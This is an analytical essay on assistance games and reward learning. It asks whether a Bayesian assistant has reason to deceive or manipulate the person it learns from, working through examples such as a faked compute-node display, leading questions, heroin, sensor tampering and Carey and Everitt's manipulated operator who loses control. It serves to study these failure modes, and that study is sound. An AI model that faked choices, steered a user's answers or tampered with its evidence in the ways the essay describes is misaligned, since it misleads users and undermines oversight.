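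*Human irrationality* (2021) also studies a robot that learns rewards, and compares the harm from human irrationality with the harm from modeling that irrationality incorrectly. When the robot knew how the simulated human was irrational, the irrationality sometimes hindered its learning and sometimes helped. When it instead assumed a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 10, the wrong assumption hurt its learning far more than the irrationality itself had helped or hindered it. In one case, a short-sighted human walks to a nearby reward because she can't see the one farther away, and the robot concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

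### A false choice on the compute cluster

In the second example, the user makes no mistakes. She has to pick one of two nodes, or machines, on a computing cluster. Each node is optimized for either graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs come from either AMD or Intel. She has a strong preference between GPU and CPU nodes and a weak one between AMD and Intel. The assistant knows neither preference, and later it must choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her.

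Today both nodes are CPU nodes, one AMD and one Intel. If the assistant lets her see this, she will pick her favorite brand, and the assistant will learn nothing about whether she prefers CPU or GPU nodes, which is what matters later. But the assistant can also alter the display so that one node looks like a GPU node. If she takes the display at face value, her pick reveals which type she prefers.

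Emmons and colleagues make her favorite brand worth 1 today and the right type of node worth 10 later. If each preference is equally likely to go either way, the averages are:

| What she sees | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real choice | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The false choice | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

The false choice lowers her payoff by half a unit today, because she can no longer tell which brand she is picking. It adds 5 units later, because the assistant no longer has to guess. The assistant's best response is therefore to fake the choice, for a net gain of 4.5 units.

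The assistant is steering the evidence, because it changes what she does in order to learn about θ from it. It does so by deceiving her. The display leads her to believe that a GPU node is available when it isn't, and the plan depends on how she responds. The false belief itself has no value, consistent with the honesty argument, but the answer it produces is worth 5. The assistant's human model is correct, it reads her answer correctly, and she ends up better off, so the argument fails even without misspecification.

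As with the filtered software list, a user who knew the policy would not be misled. If half the time the real choice is between a GPU node and a CPU node, she would think there was a 50% chance that the GPU node exists. She would still do best to pick by her strong preference, so the assistant would learn just as much. In this example, it could therefore tell her about the practice without losing anything. Unlike the software filter, though, the false display gives her no new information, so it interferes at the policy level as well as the action level.

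Proposition 5.2 states formally that there is a game in which, for every optimal pair of policies, the human does not act naively, or the assistant interferes at both levels, or both. The game also has an optimal pair in which the human acts naively and the assistant interferes. This remains true if the assistant has no private information, and also if it can send the human any message.

The game also has an optimal pair without interference, as Theorem 4.2 requires. In that pair, the user sees the two real CPU nodes and, whatever their brands, picks the first to signal that she prefers GPU nodes or the second to signal that she prefers CPU nodes. This also earns 10.5. But she and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand, and she would have to ignore which of the two nodes she would rather have. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, and the requirement that she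 act naively rules it out.

Messages from the assistant don't help because the human has the missing information, but messages from her do, as Theorem 5.3 showed. If the assistant shows her the real choice and also asks which type of node she prefers, her payoff is 11 minus the burden of answering, so asking beats faking unless that burden is more than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues reply that they have in mind an assistant with many decisions to make, where asking each time would be cumbersome. That is fair if each decision depends on a different preference. If they all depend on the same one, a single question is enough, since θ doesn't change during the game.

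### When her answer means less than the assistant thinks

The false choice is valuable only if her answer is informative. If she picks at random with probability q and otherwise picks what she prefers, her answer indicates the right type of node with probability 1 − q/2, and the later reward falls from 10 to 10 − 5q.

What this does to the case for deception depends on where she is careless. If she is equally careless about the real choice, that choice loses value too, and faking gains

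(10.5 − 5q) − (6 − 0.5q) = 4.5 − 4.5q

The gain from faking is never negative. A Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1, choosing between options one unit apart, corresponds to q = 0.54, and faking still gains about 2.1. An assistant that wrongly assumes q = 0 will overestimate the gain, but it won't lose by faking.

She might be careless only about the false choice, for example because she knows AMD and Intel well but has never used a GPU node, and clicks on anything when the display offers her one. Faking then gains 4.5 − 5q, which is negative when q is above 0.9. At q = 1, an assistant that assumes q = 0 expects to gain 4.5 by deceiving her but loses 0.5.

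These are extreme values of q, but the threshold drops quickly if the deception has a cost of its own. Suppose she wastes time finding out why her job is running on the wrong kind of machine, and this costs her 2. Even if she is equally careless about both choices, the gain is now 2.5 − 4.5q, which is negative when q is above 0.56. An assistant that assumes q = 0 would go on faking the choice for all of these users. (With this cost, the false display no longer meets the formal definition of interference, which requires equal rewards, but it is still deception.)

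An error about what a user's choices mean can do more damage than an error about how random they are. Suppose GPU time is rationed, and a user who strongly prefers GPU nodes is saving her allowance for a big job. When the display offers her a GPU node today, she picks the CPU node. The assistant, which assumes that she picks what she likes, concludes that she prefers CPU nodes and later gives her the wrong type. She gets 0.5 in total, compared with an average of 6 if it had shown her the real choice and guessed. She hasn't made a mistake, and no value of q describes her. If the assistant knew that users save their allowance, it would see that it could learn little from her answer and would have less reason to fake the choice.

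An assistant can also influence the evidence it gets about a human without showing them anything false. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, a self-driving car edges towards another driver's lane to see how she reacts, because attentive drivers brake and distracted drivers carry on. The designers gave the car an explicit bonus for reducing its uncertainty so that it would do this. The other driver sees what the car is doing, but she may well misjudge why.

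The assistant that Zhu and colleagues study uses its proposals to learn about the user. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, she will probably reject the proposal that reveals most about how hard she finds it to evaluate changes. In their example, with κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a proposal's value equals its distance d, and the penalty grows with d². She is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at d = 2, but the most informative proposal is at about d = 3, where she accepts only about 17% of the time. In simulations, a planner that took account of what it would learn from each response did better than simpler ones when the difficulty of evaluating proposals was the main obstacle.

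Such probes are more honest than a false display because the user can have what she is offered. They may still mislead her if she assumes that the assistant always proposes what it thinks is best for her now. The assistant could avoid this by telling her that it is trying something out. Like the false choice, the probes also depend on the human model. If the assistant misjudges why she rejects a proposal, it will learn the wrong thing from the rejection.

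### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also ran a simulation to measure how the incentive to interfere varies with the human's rationality and the assistant's private information. A user chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1. She sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, from none to four. She chooses only among the products that aren't hidden, using the Boltzmann rule and their first quality alone. The assistant's best strategy is to hide the products with the lowest second quality, counting any second quality it can't see as 0.5.

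Each setting had 30,000 trials. In the first experiment, the assistant saw the second quality of two products, and β took nine values from 0.01 to 100. At β = 0.01, the user picked almost at random, and the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for her. As β rose, hiding products did more harm because it wasted what she knew about them.

At the two extremes, the averages can be worked out exactly:

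| Products hidden | User picks at random | User always picks the highest quality she sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.052 | 1.352 |
| 2 | 1.083 | 1.333 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.292 |
| 4 | 1.208 | 1.208 |

Even a user who never makes mistakes does slightly better if the assistant hides one product, because the assistant has information she lacks. In the second experiment, Emmons and colleagues varied how many products the assistant could assess. When it could assess none, each additional hidden product lowered the payoff. Hiding became more beneficial as the assistant could assess more products. When it can assess all five, the same exact calculation shows that hiding two and hiding three are equally good, and better than hiding any other number, for a user who never makes mistakes.

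The table also shows how much the user loses when the assistant uses the wrong β. If the assistant mistakes a perfectly consistent user for a random one, it hides four products, and she gets 1.208 instead of 1.352. If it mistakes a random user for a consistent one, it hides only one product, and she gets 1.052 instead of 1.208. The two losses are about the same size, unlike in the flags example.

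With the flags, the assistant withheld too much when it overestimated the user's rationality, but here it hides too much when it underestimates her rationality. This is because she could still choose either flag after reading the summary, whereas she can't choose a hidden product, and the less reliable she is, the more she gains from having bad options removed. Assuming a low β is therefore not a general safeguard, since it would make an assistant more forthcoming with manuals but also more inclined to make people's choices for them.

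## Can a wrong model give a Bayesian assistant a reason to steer its evidence?

On the compute cluster, the assistant deceived the user to find out what she wanted. A worse assistant might influence what she says so that it "learns" she wants something easy. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) argued that assistance games could produce such assistants. He considered an assistant that can predict and manipulate what humans do, but assumes they are perfectly rational. It can make a person confirm, by words or actions, that the easiest goal to satisfy is the right one. A poorly specified human model and the aim of maximizing whatever reward it learns are enough to cause this, even if nobody programs the assistant to avoid learning.

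Two other alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor, disputed this in the comments. Their exchange is directly relevant to what happens when the assistant's model of the human is wrong.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano asked Armstrong to suppose that designers wrongly assume humans are perfectly reliable, so the assistant believes that anyone who says they like death really does. In this example, death is the easier goal to achieve, and the assistant could easily get a person to say they like it. Christiano argued that the assistant would have no reason to do so. If it updates on the statement, it must not recognize that its own action produced the statement, and then it has no reason to act in order to produce it. He saw no third possibility, even for a completely misspecified model, and wrote: "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior."

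He allowed two exceptions, though he thought designers would choose neither. They could specify directly how the assistant should update on what it observes, instead of giving it a model and having it apply Bayes' rule, or they could give it a model in which its actions cause the person's preferences.

Christiano did not deny that some learning agents resist learning. He linked to an essay, reproduced in the online encyclopedia Arbital, about a delivery robot that thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants an item at home and a 40% chance that he wants it at the office. The robot adopts the likelier goal, home delivery, and judges every plan by it. Its route passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If he sees the robot, he may redirect it to the office, so the robot scores meeting him at 0.6 and a detour around the restaurant at 1, and it takes the detour. One remedy is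 to treat what the user wants as an ordinary unknown fact, and to score each plan by what the robot will believe after everything it is going to observe. The detour then scores 0.6 and the meeting scores 1.

Armstrong answered that this removes only the naive version of the problem. Suppose trips to the office use more energy than trips home, and the robot's designers define the right destination as whatever the user says when asked. The robot will then make the user say "home" if it can. Christiano replied that it would be far more natural to treat the user's words as effects of a preference he already had.

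Armstrong then gave an example in which the assistant's model is wrong but its reasoning is still Bayesian. Someone threatens a person with a gun and tells them to report that they are perfectly happy. An assistant with a sensible human model will conclude that the person is lying. One that assumes humans are rational will conclude that people really like being threatened in this way. (Strictly speaking, a rational person would lie at gunpoint, so the harmful assumption is that people are sincere.)

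This example shows that an assistant can draw a terrible conclusion after a threat. To threaten people in order to reach that conclusion, it would have to foresee the answer and also intend to believe it. Christiano claims that no Bayesian can do both.

### Conservation of expected evidence

His claim rests on a principle called conservation of expected evidence, which Armstrong had derived himself a year earlier. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) compares it to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which roughly says that an agent who knows what it will believe later should believe it now.

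Let b(θ) be the assistant's current belief in θ, a its action, and o what the human then says or does. The human model is P(o | θ, a). Before acting, the assistant forecasts her response by averaging over the goals she might have:

P(o | a) = Σ b(θ) P(o | θ, a)

After it observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b(θ) P(o | θ, a) / P(o | a). The assistant's forecast of its own new belief is the average of this over all the responses it thinks possible:

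Σ P(o | a) × b(θ) P(o | θ, a) / P(o | a) = b(θ) Σ P(o | θ, a) = b(θ)

The forecast P(o | a) cancels, and the probabilities of everything she might say add up to 1, so nothing on the right-hand side depends on the action. The assistant can expect to become more certain, but not of one goal in particular.

In an example from Taylor, an assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Heroin is worth +5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, and the assistant assumes that people describe their tastes correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have just been given heroin. It therefore calculates the probability that she will say she likes it as 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Its belief that she likes heroin will rise to 73% if she says she does and fall to 14% if she says she doesn't. The average of these, weighted by 0.44 and 0.56, is still 40%. Giving her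 heroin would be worth −1 on average and would teach the assistant no more than asking, so it doesn't give her any. In reality, someone who has just had heroin will probably say she likes it, but the assistant doesn't know this and can't take it into account.

The derivation holds even if the human model is false. It requires that θ is fixed before the assistant acts, and that the assistant uses the same P to predict the human's response and to interpret it. Christiano's two exceptions each break one of these conditions. The average is taken over the assistant's own predictions, so if its model is wrong, an onlooker with a better one may be able to see that a certain action will reliably push the assistant's belief in one direction.

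Conservation of expected evidence does not rule out every manipulation, even when the model is correct. When the assistant on the compute cluster fakes a choice, its belief that the user prefers GPU nodes starts at 50% and ends at either 0 or 100%. The average stays at 50%, so the deception is consistent with the principle. In *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, from June 2016, Armstrong credits Taylor and lists stranger cases. An agent that learns its goal from people's answers could build a robot that rewires them to answer at random, or one that works out what each person was going to say and rewires them to say the opposite. Either robot would leave the average belief unchanged. A Bayesian assistant with a correct human model would have no use for them, because random answers would tell it nothing and reversed answers would tell it no more than true ones. This reasoning does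 not protect against an agent that simply adopts whatever goal people name.

### A leading question

A small invented example can test both sides. An assistant has to find out which of two goals a client has, and the two are equally likely. Pursuing the right goal is worth 10 if it is E, which is easy, and 4 if it is D, which is difficult. Pursuing the wrong goal is worth nothing. The assistant can ask a neutral question, which she answers truthfully, or a leading question, to which she always answers "E".

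An assistant with a correct model values the neutral question at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. It knows that the answer to the leading question would be uninformative and that it would then have to pursue E without learning more, so it values that question at 5 and asks the neutral one.

Now suppose the assistant believes that she answers both questions truthfully. This model is wrong but coherent, since the assistant uses it both to predict her answer and to interpret it. It expects to hear "E" half the time from either question, so both look worth 7. As Christiano said, the appeal of the easy goal doesn't affect its choice. But any small side benefit now determines which question it asks. If the leading question is quicker to ask, and this is worth 0.1, the assistant will ask it, expecting 7.1 and getting 5.1 on average. If the leading question is slower by the same amount, the assistant will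 ask the neutral question and do as well as possible.

In the third case, the assistant correctly predicts that the leading question will produce the answer "E", but still takes that answer as truthful. The leading question now looks worth 10 to the assistant, because it expects to hear "E", believe it, and succeed at the easy goal every time.

| Assistant's model | Neutral question looks worth | Leading question looks worth | Leading question is really worth |
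|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong but coherent | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Accurate prediction, wrong interpretation | 7 | 10 | 5 |

In the third case, the assistant would give up almost 3 units to ask the leading question. If it lost 2.9 units by asking, it would expect to end up with 7.1 but would actually get 2.1.

The second result still holds if the assistant recognizes some of its own influence. Suppose it believes that the leading question makes a client who wants D say "E" with probability m. It then values the question at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (1 − m) × 4 = 7 − 2m, which is never more than 7. No coherent model with these two goals can give the question a higher value, since 7 is what the assistant would expect if it knew which goal she had.

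A coherent assistant can still prefer the leading question if its model of the neutral one is also wrong. Suppose it thinks that clients answer neutral questions carelessly and get them wrong 20% of the time, but answer truthfully under a little pressure. It then values the neutral question at 5.6 and the leading question at 7, so it would give up as much as 1.4 to ask the leading one. It prefers the leading question because it thinks pressure yields better information, and it has no preference between the answers "E" and "D". But pressing the client is still steering the evidence, and the wrong model gives the assistant a reason to do it. So Christiano's argument covers attempts to push beliefs towards an easy goal, but not mistakes about which methods get honest answers.

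In many of the damaging cases, the assistant has no reason to steer its evidence. *CIRL Wireheading* describes an assistant that can be in one of two states and whose sensors are faulty in one of them. When the supervisor tries to leave the faulty state, the assistant sees this as a choice to stay. It assumes its sensors are working, so it concludes that the supervisor likes this state best and keeps them there from then on. It didn't enter the state to get that reading. A commenter suggested replacing the sensor fault with a human who acts irrationally in one state, perhaps because of drugs or propaganda, and the post's author agreed that this could be modeled in much the same way. Such an assistant learns the wrong thing by accident and then acts on it as firmly as if it were right.

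### Accurate prediction with a wrong interpretation

Taylor suspected that Armstrong had the third case in mind. Her reconstruction has one model, P, that predicts what the human will do after each action, and another, Q, that infers what she wants from what she does. The assistant scores each action by

Σ P(o | a) Σ Q(θ | o, a) R(a; θ)

With her heroin numbers, P now correctly predicts that someone given heroin will say she likes it. Under Q, people are still right about their tastes 80% of the time, so after hearing her say this, the assistant will be 73% sure that she likes it. Giving her heroin therefore scores 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or about +2.3. The assistant with a single model scored it at −1, even though the drug and the person were the same.

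Taylor objected that this design is inconsistent with the work on CIRL and that, as far as she knew, no one had advocated it. Christiano also found it strange to have two models, since ordinarily a single model would both predict the person's behavior and contain the person's values. He added that if the interpretive model is bad, the assistant will do badly anyway, and a second model is unlikely to help.

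But someone could build such an assistant by accident. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyzes an agent that learns what counts as success at chess from a reward signal. The agent uses one set of beliefs, B, to predict the signal and another, C, to infer the goal from it. In the paper's example, it initially gives a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent can tamper with its sensor so that the signal always reads +1. Using B, it correctly predicts this reading, but using C, it treats a +1 after a loss as proof that losing is good. It therefore values losing on purpose with a tampered sensor at +1 and prefers this to the neutral position, even though losing is worth −1/3 by its initial beliefs.

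Everitt and Hutter explain why designers might end up in this situation. An agent can learn to predict its signals from experience, but designers must specify how to interpret them. Specifying every way an action might corrupt a signal is hard when a neural network represents the world in terms nobody can read. They expect the most straightforward implementations of inverse reinforcement learning to have the same problem.

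Their remedy is to allow only actions for which B and C forecast the same signals. They prove that under this constraint, the agent's expected belief after acting equals its belief before, which restores the conservation of expected evidence. For the assistant with the client, the constraint would rule out the leading question, because its predictor gives the answer "E" a probability of 100% and its interpretation gives it only 50%. The constraint removes the pressure towards easy goals without needing a list of manipulative actions, but it can still allow questions that mislead the assistant by accident. If a question made every client name the goal she doesn't want, both forecasts would still be 50%, although the assistant would be wrong every time.

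Armstrong's 2015 paper gives another example of the same split. An agent is unsure whether its goal is to bake cakes or to kill people, and it can either bake one cake or kill three people. It knows that if it asks, it will be told that baking cakes is right, but its belief stays at 50–50 until it asks. Asking is worth 1, because it will then bake one cake. Killing three people without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, because the agent gives a 50% chance that killing is its goal, so it does that instead. A Bayesian agent that knew in advance what a trustworthy answer would be would already believe that answer.

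### Liking heroin if X happens

Armstrong rejected Taylor's reconstruction. He said an assistant can predict that a person will want more heroin after being given it and still assume she is rational, as long as her goal doesn't have to be simple. The assistant can conclude that humans like heroin if someone forces it on them. If a goal that refers to the assistant's own actions seems suspicious, it can refer instead to some minor event X that happens only when the assistant forces heroin on her.

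This is a more serious challenge to Christiano's claim than his own comments suggest. Suppose an assistant believes that clients are always sincere, and correctly predicts that all of them will say "E" to the leading question and half of them will say "E" to the neutral one. It can explain these answers by supposing that half of clients always want E, while the rest want E if asked the leading question and D otherwise. Under this model, the neutral question is worth 7 and the leading question is worth 10, because everybody wants E after being asked the leading question.

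This assistant is a coherent Bayesian that uses one model, predicts accurately, and treats each client's goal as fixed before it acts. It also conserves expected evidence, because the leading question leaves its belief about which kind of client it has at exactly 50–50. Its beliefs about θ don't move because the manipulation is now part of θ. But it still has a reason worth 3 units to manipulate the client, and if clients are in fact suggestible, it will get 5 instead of 7.

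Whether this can happen depends on which goals the designers gave some prior probability. If they allowed only "E" and "D", the assistant is stuck with the second row of the table. If they allowed conditional goals but made them very unlikely, experience can still make them likely. Suppose the assistant starts with a 1% belief that clients in general want E after a leading question, and otherwise believes that their goals don't depend on how it asks. It happens to ask ten clients the leading question, perhaps because it is quicker, and all ten say "E". The chance of this was 1 in 1,024 if their goals don't depend on the question and 100% if they do, so the assistant is now 91% sure that they do. It values the next leading question at about 9.7. Taylor had asked whether Armstrong's worry was that the assistant's model would make bad predictions and that the assistant would replace it over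 time. Here the assistant replaces its model through ordinary Bayesian learning, which gives it a strong reason to manipulate when it had none before.

It would help to give the assistant a third hypothesis, the true one, that clients are suggestible and say "E" under pressure whatever they want. But this predicts exactly the same answers as the conditional hypothesis, so no number of answers will favor one over the other. If the assistant gives probability w to the conditional hypothesis and the rest to suggestibility, the leading question is worth 10w + 5(1 − w), or 5 + 5w. It beats the neutral question when w is above 0.4, and clients' answers never change w from the value the designers set. Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the difficulty is general, because observing behavior is not enough to separate goals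 from biases.

Designers can't simply forbid conditional goals, because many ordinary goals have the same form as wanting heroin if X happens. People want food when they are hungry, and many would want an operation only if they had consented to it. A preference for simple goals should help rule out the more contrived versions of X, but Armstrong has pointed out that a person who wants whatever stimulates her opioid receptors looks simpler than any real human.

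Christiano and Armstrong were closer to agreement by the end of the thread than their opening comments suggest. Armstrong said he had not seen a decent Bayesian approach to learning values. Christiano agreed in some sense, since it is very hard to specify how observations relate to preferences, and said this would be a more direct criticism of inverse reinforcement learning. They still disagreed about whether designers would ever write down a model with these faults.

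### When the first move decides which goal she pursues

Armstrong later restated the objection in the formal terms of the assistance game. The game opens in a state where no reward is at stake and where neither player's action affects what comes next, so the assistant's first move ought not to matter. But one of its possible first moves is manipulative: it might trick the human, drug her or expose her to effective propaganda. After this move, she behaves as if her reward parameters were θ′. After any other move, she follows her real parameters, θ. Writing I for a quantity that is 1 if the assistant manipulated her and 0 if it didn't, her policy is

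I × (best policy for θ′) + (1 − I) × (best policy for θ)

The assistant knows that her policy has this form, but not what θ and θ′ are. It could treat her as partly irrational and try to infer her real goal, but then it would have to assume which half of her behavior is irrational. The problem would not arise if the assistant could recognize its own manipulative moves as manipulative.

Alternatively, it could take her to be rational in both cases. In the standard game, no single set of reward parameters fits, because the reward depends only on the current state and actions, and the state doesn't record whether the assistant manipulated her. Armstrong argues that the assistant is then in effect choosing her goal with its first move, and that it will choose whichever one it expects to be easier. If the designers let rewards depend on the whole history, a single compound goal does fit:

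R″ = I × R(θ′) + (1 − I) × R(θ)

The assistant can now be described as only learning about a fixed goal, as Christiano required. Armstrong replies that this description is false, because the human knows θ, not the compound, and that the assistant still picks the goal in practice. If θ is D and θ′ is E, the first move decides whether the human spends the game pursuing D or E, and an assistant that believes in the compound goal will prefer E.

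Her behavior doesn't even determine how strong this preference should be. Multiplying every reward for a goal by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy. If the rewards for D were three times as large, making success worth 12, she would act the same in both branches, but the assistant would do better not to manipulate her. Since nothing she does can reveal the right scale, the choice depends on the prior. Armstrong suggested that designers could choose scales that make the branches look equally good to the assistant, so that it gains nothing by steering her toward either. But they would first have to recognize that the goal is a compound of two others.

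The construction does not refute the honesty argument for an assistant with a correct human model. Such an assistant would know that a manipulated human pursues θ′ while her reward still depends on θ. It would learn nothing from her behavior after the manipulation, and her efforts would be wasted on the wrong goal. But the construction does show that a correct model must include more than her policy, because an assistant could know everything she would do, including after every possible manipulation, and still be wrong about what she wants.

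### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Four years after the thread, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) precisely defined the properties at issue. It defines a learning process as any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the complete history h of actions and observations. The agent also has a prior over environments μ, which determine what it observes after each action.

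A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is to be right, so that the agent's actions can only help it find out which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

A reward-learning process is unriggable if the reward function the agent ends up with, averaged over all the histories that might follow, is the same for every policy the agent could adopt, and riggable otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the proof uses much the same algebra as the conservation of expected evidence.

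In their example, a child is choosing between two careers, banker and doctor, and treats the answer of the first parent asked as final. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1. If the child believes that the parents agree, the learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the learning is riggable, because the child chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask.

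In the intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, so the child expects a 50% chance of each career whichever parent it asks. The process is therefore unriggable, but it isn't uninfluenceable, because the environment alone doesn't determine the right career. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career would have to be banking for a child who asks her and medicine for a child who asks him.

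Armstrong and colleagues show that an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if its side loses. The chance that its goal will be "white wins" is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

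A riggable process can lead to choices that are worse by every standard the agent might adopt. If asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, asking her is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. The child asks her anyway, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable learners never make such a sacrifice, and that every riggable process would make one under some relabeling of its reward functions. A reader of *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a version closer to the heroin example. An agent can give someone heroin or first ask whether she wants it. If it gives her the drug, it will see her ecstasy and conclude that giving it was worth 5 and asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, she will say no, and it will conclude that giving the drug is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking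 is better by 2 on either view, but the agent gives her heroin because it expects 5 from doing so and only 1 from asking.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid. An agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, and lost 0.1 points for each step. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them. Until it asked, it gave the two careers equal weight, so it went straight to the money and calculated its score as 4.9. Its true score was −0.1, and it could have scored 0.9 by collecting the stethoscope. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent went to ask her before collecting the money and scored 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9.

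In these terms, the assistant that predicts the client's answer accurately but misinterprets it has a riggable process, because asking the leading question raises its expected belief in E from 50% to 100%. The assistant with the wrong but coherent model has an uninfluenceable process. This is possible because both definitions are relative to the agent's own prior over environments, which may be false. In the grid experiments, an agent that believed its parents always agreed went to the father because he was nearer. If the father disagreed with the mother and her answer was right, the same route would earn −0.3. The agent would end up with the wrong career even though it had no reason to prefer the father's answer.

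The assistant that believes in conditional goals also counts as uninfluenceable, because Armstrong and colleagues allow a reward function to depend on the whole history, so "E after a leading question, and otherwise D" is a single reward function. They note that any learning process leads to the same behavior as maximizing one fixed reward function, which is the average of the possible ones weighted by their probabilities after each history. Nobody can therefore tell from an agent's behavior alone whether its learning is riggable. The assistant with two models and the assistant with conditional goals both value the leading question at 10 and the neutral one at 7, so they would make the same choice between them whatever the penalty for asking the leading one.

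Armstrong and colleagues propose making any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent pursue the goal it would have learned under some default policy, whatever it actually does. In the client's case, the default could be the neutral question, so that the right goal is whatever she would have said in reply. The leading question then gives the assistant no information about that reply and is worth 5, even if the assistant thinks clients are perfectly sincere. On the grid, the default was to ask the mother, which worked because her answer was assumed to be correct in the experiment. For a real assistant, the designers would have to pick a default that gets honest answers, so they would need to know in advance which ways of asking are leading.

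## An operator whose reaction to manipulation is misjudged

The assistant that preferred the leading question didn't realize that the question changed the client's answer. An assistant can also knowingly distort what someone says because it thinks it can undo the distortion. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a small example of an assistance-game agent that does this. They use it to show that such an agent can escape human control, but it also tests the honesty argument well, because the assistant shares the operator's payoff and reasons correctly from its model.

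### Three options and a shifted request

An operator wants the assistant to do one of three equally likely things: switch itself off, do task 1, or do task 2. The assistant first decides whether to manipulate her. She then makes a request, and the assistant picks one of the three options.

If the assistant leaves her alone, she asks for what she wants. If it manipulates her, her request moves one place around the cycle off → task 1 → task 2 → off. A "forward" operator names the option after the one she wants, and a "backward" operator names the option before it. Both players receive

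U = s(2[d = l] + εm − 1)

Here s is 1 if the assistant stays on and 0 if it switches off, [d = l] is 1 if it does what the operator wants and 0 otherwise, and m is 1 if it manipulated her. Switching off is therefore worth 0, doing the right task is worth 1, and doing the wrong task is worth −1. Manipulation adds a bonus of ε to either task. Since U is the operator's own utility, she gets the bonus too.

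Suppose ε = 0.1 and the assistant is sure that the operator is forward. If it leaves her alone and does as she asks, it earns 0 when she wants it off and 1 in the other two cases, for an average of 2/3. If it manipulates her, it can move her request back one place and recover what she wants. It would then do the right thing as often as before and collect the bonus whenever it did a task:

| She wants | Forward operator asks for | Assistant does | Payoff | Backward operator asks for | Assistant does | Payoff |
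|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Task 1 | Off | 0 | Task 2 | Task 1 | −0.9 |
| Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 1 | 1.1 | Off | Task 2 | −0.9 |
| Task 2 | Off | Task 2 | 1.1 | Task 1 | Off | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.73 | | | −0.60 |

So the assistant manipulates her, because it expects to get 0.73 by doing so and 0.67 by leaving her alone. If she is backward, its correction moves her request further from what she wants, and it never does the right thing. In general, manipulating her gets it (2/3)(1 + ε) if it is right about her and −(2/3)(1 − ε) if it is wrong. Leaving her alone gets it 2/3 whichever type of operator she is, because the two types differ only in how they respond to manipulation.

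These payoffs are partly reconstructed because the published example is inconsistent. The printed formula omits ε, which makes the bonus 1. Manipulation would then earn 4/3 if the assistant is right and 0 if it is wrong, but Carey and Everitt report "greater than 2/3" and −2/3, which fit only a small bonus. The formula for the request also uses the shutdown variable where it should use the manipulation variable, since the assistant decides whether to switch off only after hearing the request.

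The second operator also has two conflicting descriptions. According to the appendix text, she reports her preference accurately even when manipulated. In the figure and its caption, manipulation changes her request, and the figure shows a shift of two places, which is the same as one place back in a cycle of three. The figure is almost certainly right, because the decoding rule that Carey and Everitt give for this operator recovers her preference only if the shift is two places. Carey reprints the example in his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), without resolving the conflict. Theloss is the same either way, because an assistant that corrected for a forward shift would still average −0.6 if manipulation had no effect on the operator.

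### Distorting the evidence without expecting to lose any

This assistant is a coherent Bayesian with a single model, so it conserves expected evidence and gains nothing by pushing its beliefs toward an easy goal. It manipulates the operator to get the bonus, and its model predicts that it will lose no information by doing so.

If the assistant's model of the operator is right, this is correct. A listener who knows the code loses no information, as with the backup reports that swapped "done" and "failed". But nobody has agreed on this code. The operator doesn't choose how manipulation affects her, and the assistant has only assumed how it does.

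An assistant whose model allows for its own influence on people may still manipulate them. Allowing for that influence helped with the leading question only because the question made the client's answer useless. An operator whose request shifts predictably still gives a useful answer, so the assistant has to understand how its influence changes each possible answer. A mistake about the direction of the change is enough to turn a gain of 0.07 into a loss of 1.27, compared with leaving the operator alone.

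Whether the assistant deceives the operator depends on how the manipulation works, which the example leaves open. It could involve a false belief, for example if the assistant moves the labels on her three buttons by one place. If she reads the labels, she will press the wrong button, and the assistant can correct for this. But if she presses by habit, the assistant will apply the same correction to a button she chose correctly, so when she presses the one that has always switched it off, it will start task 2.

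### How large the bonus has to be

An assistant that is certain about the operator will manipulate her for any bonus above zero, because it believes it will learn exactly what she wants whether or not it manipulates her. With ε = 0.01, it expects to gain less than 0.007, but if it is wrong, it loses 1.33 compared with leaving her alone. If manipulation instead carried a small net penalty, the assistant would leave her alone. Designers could add such a penalty, but they would first need a way to recognize manipulation.

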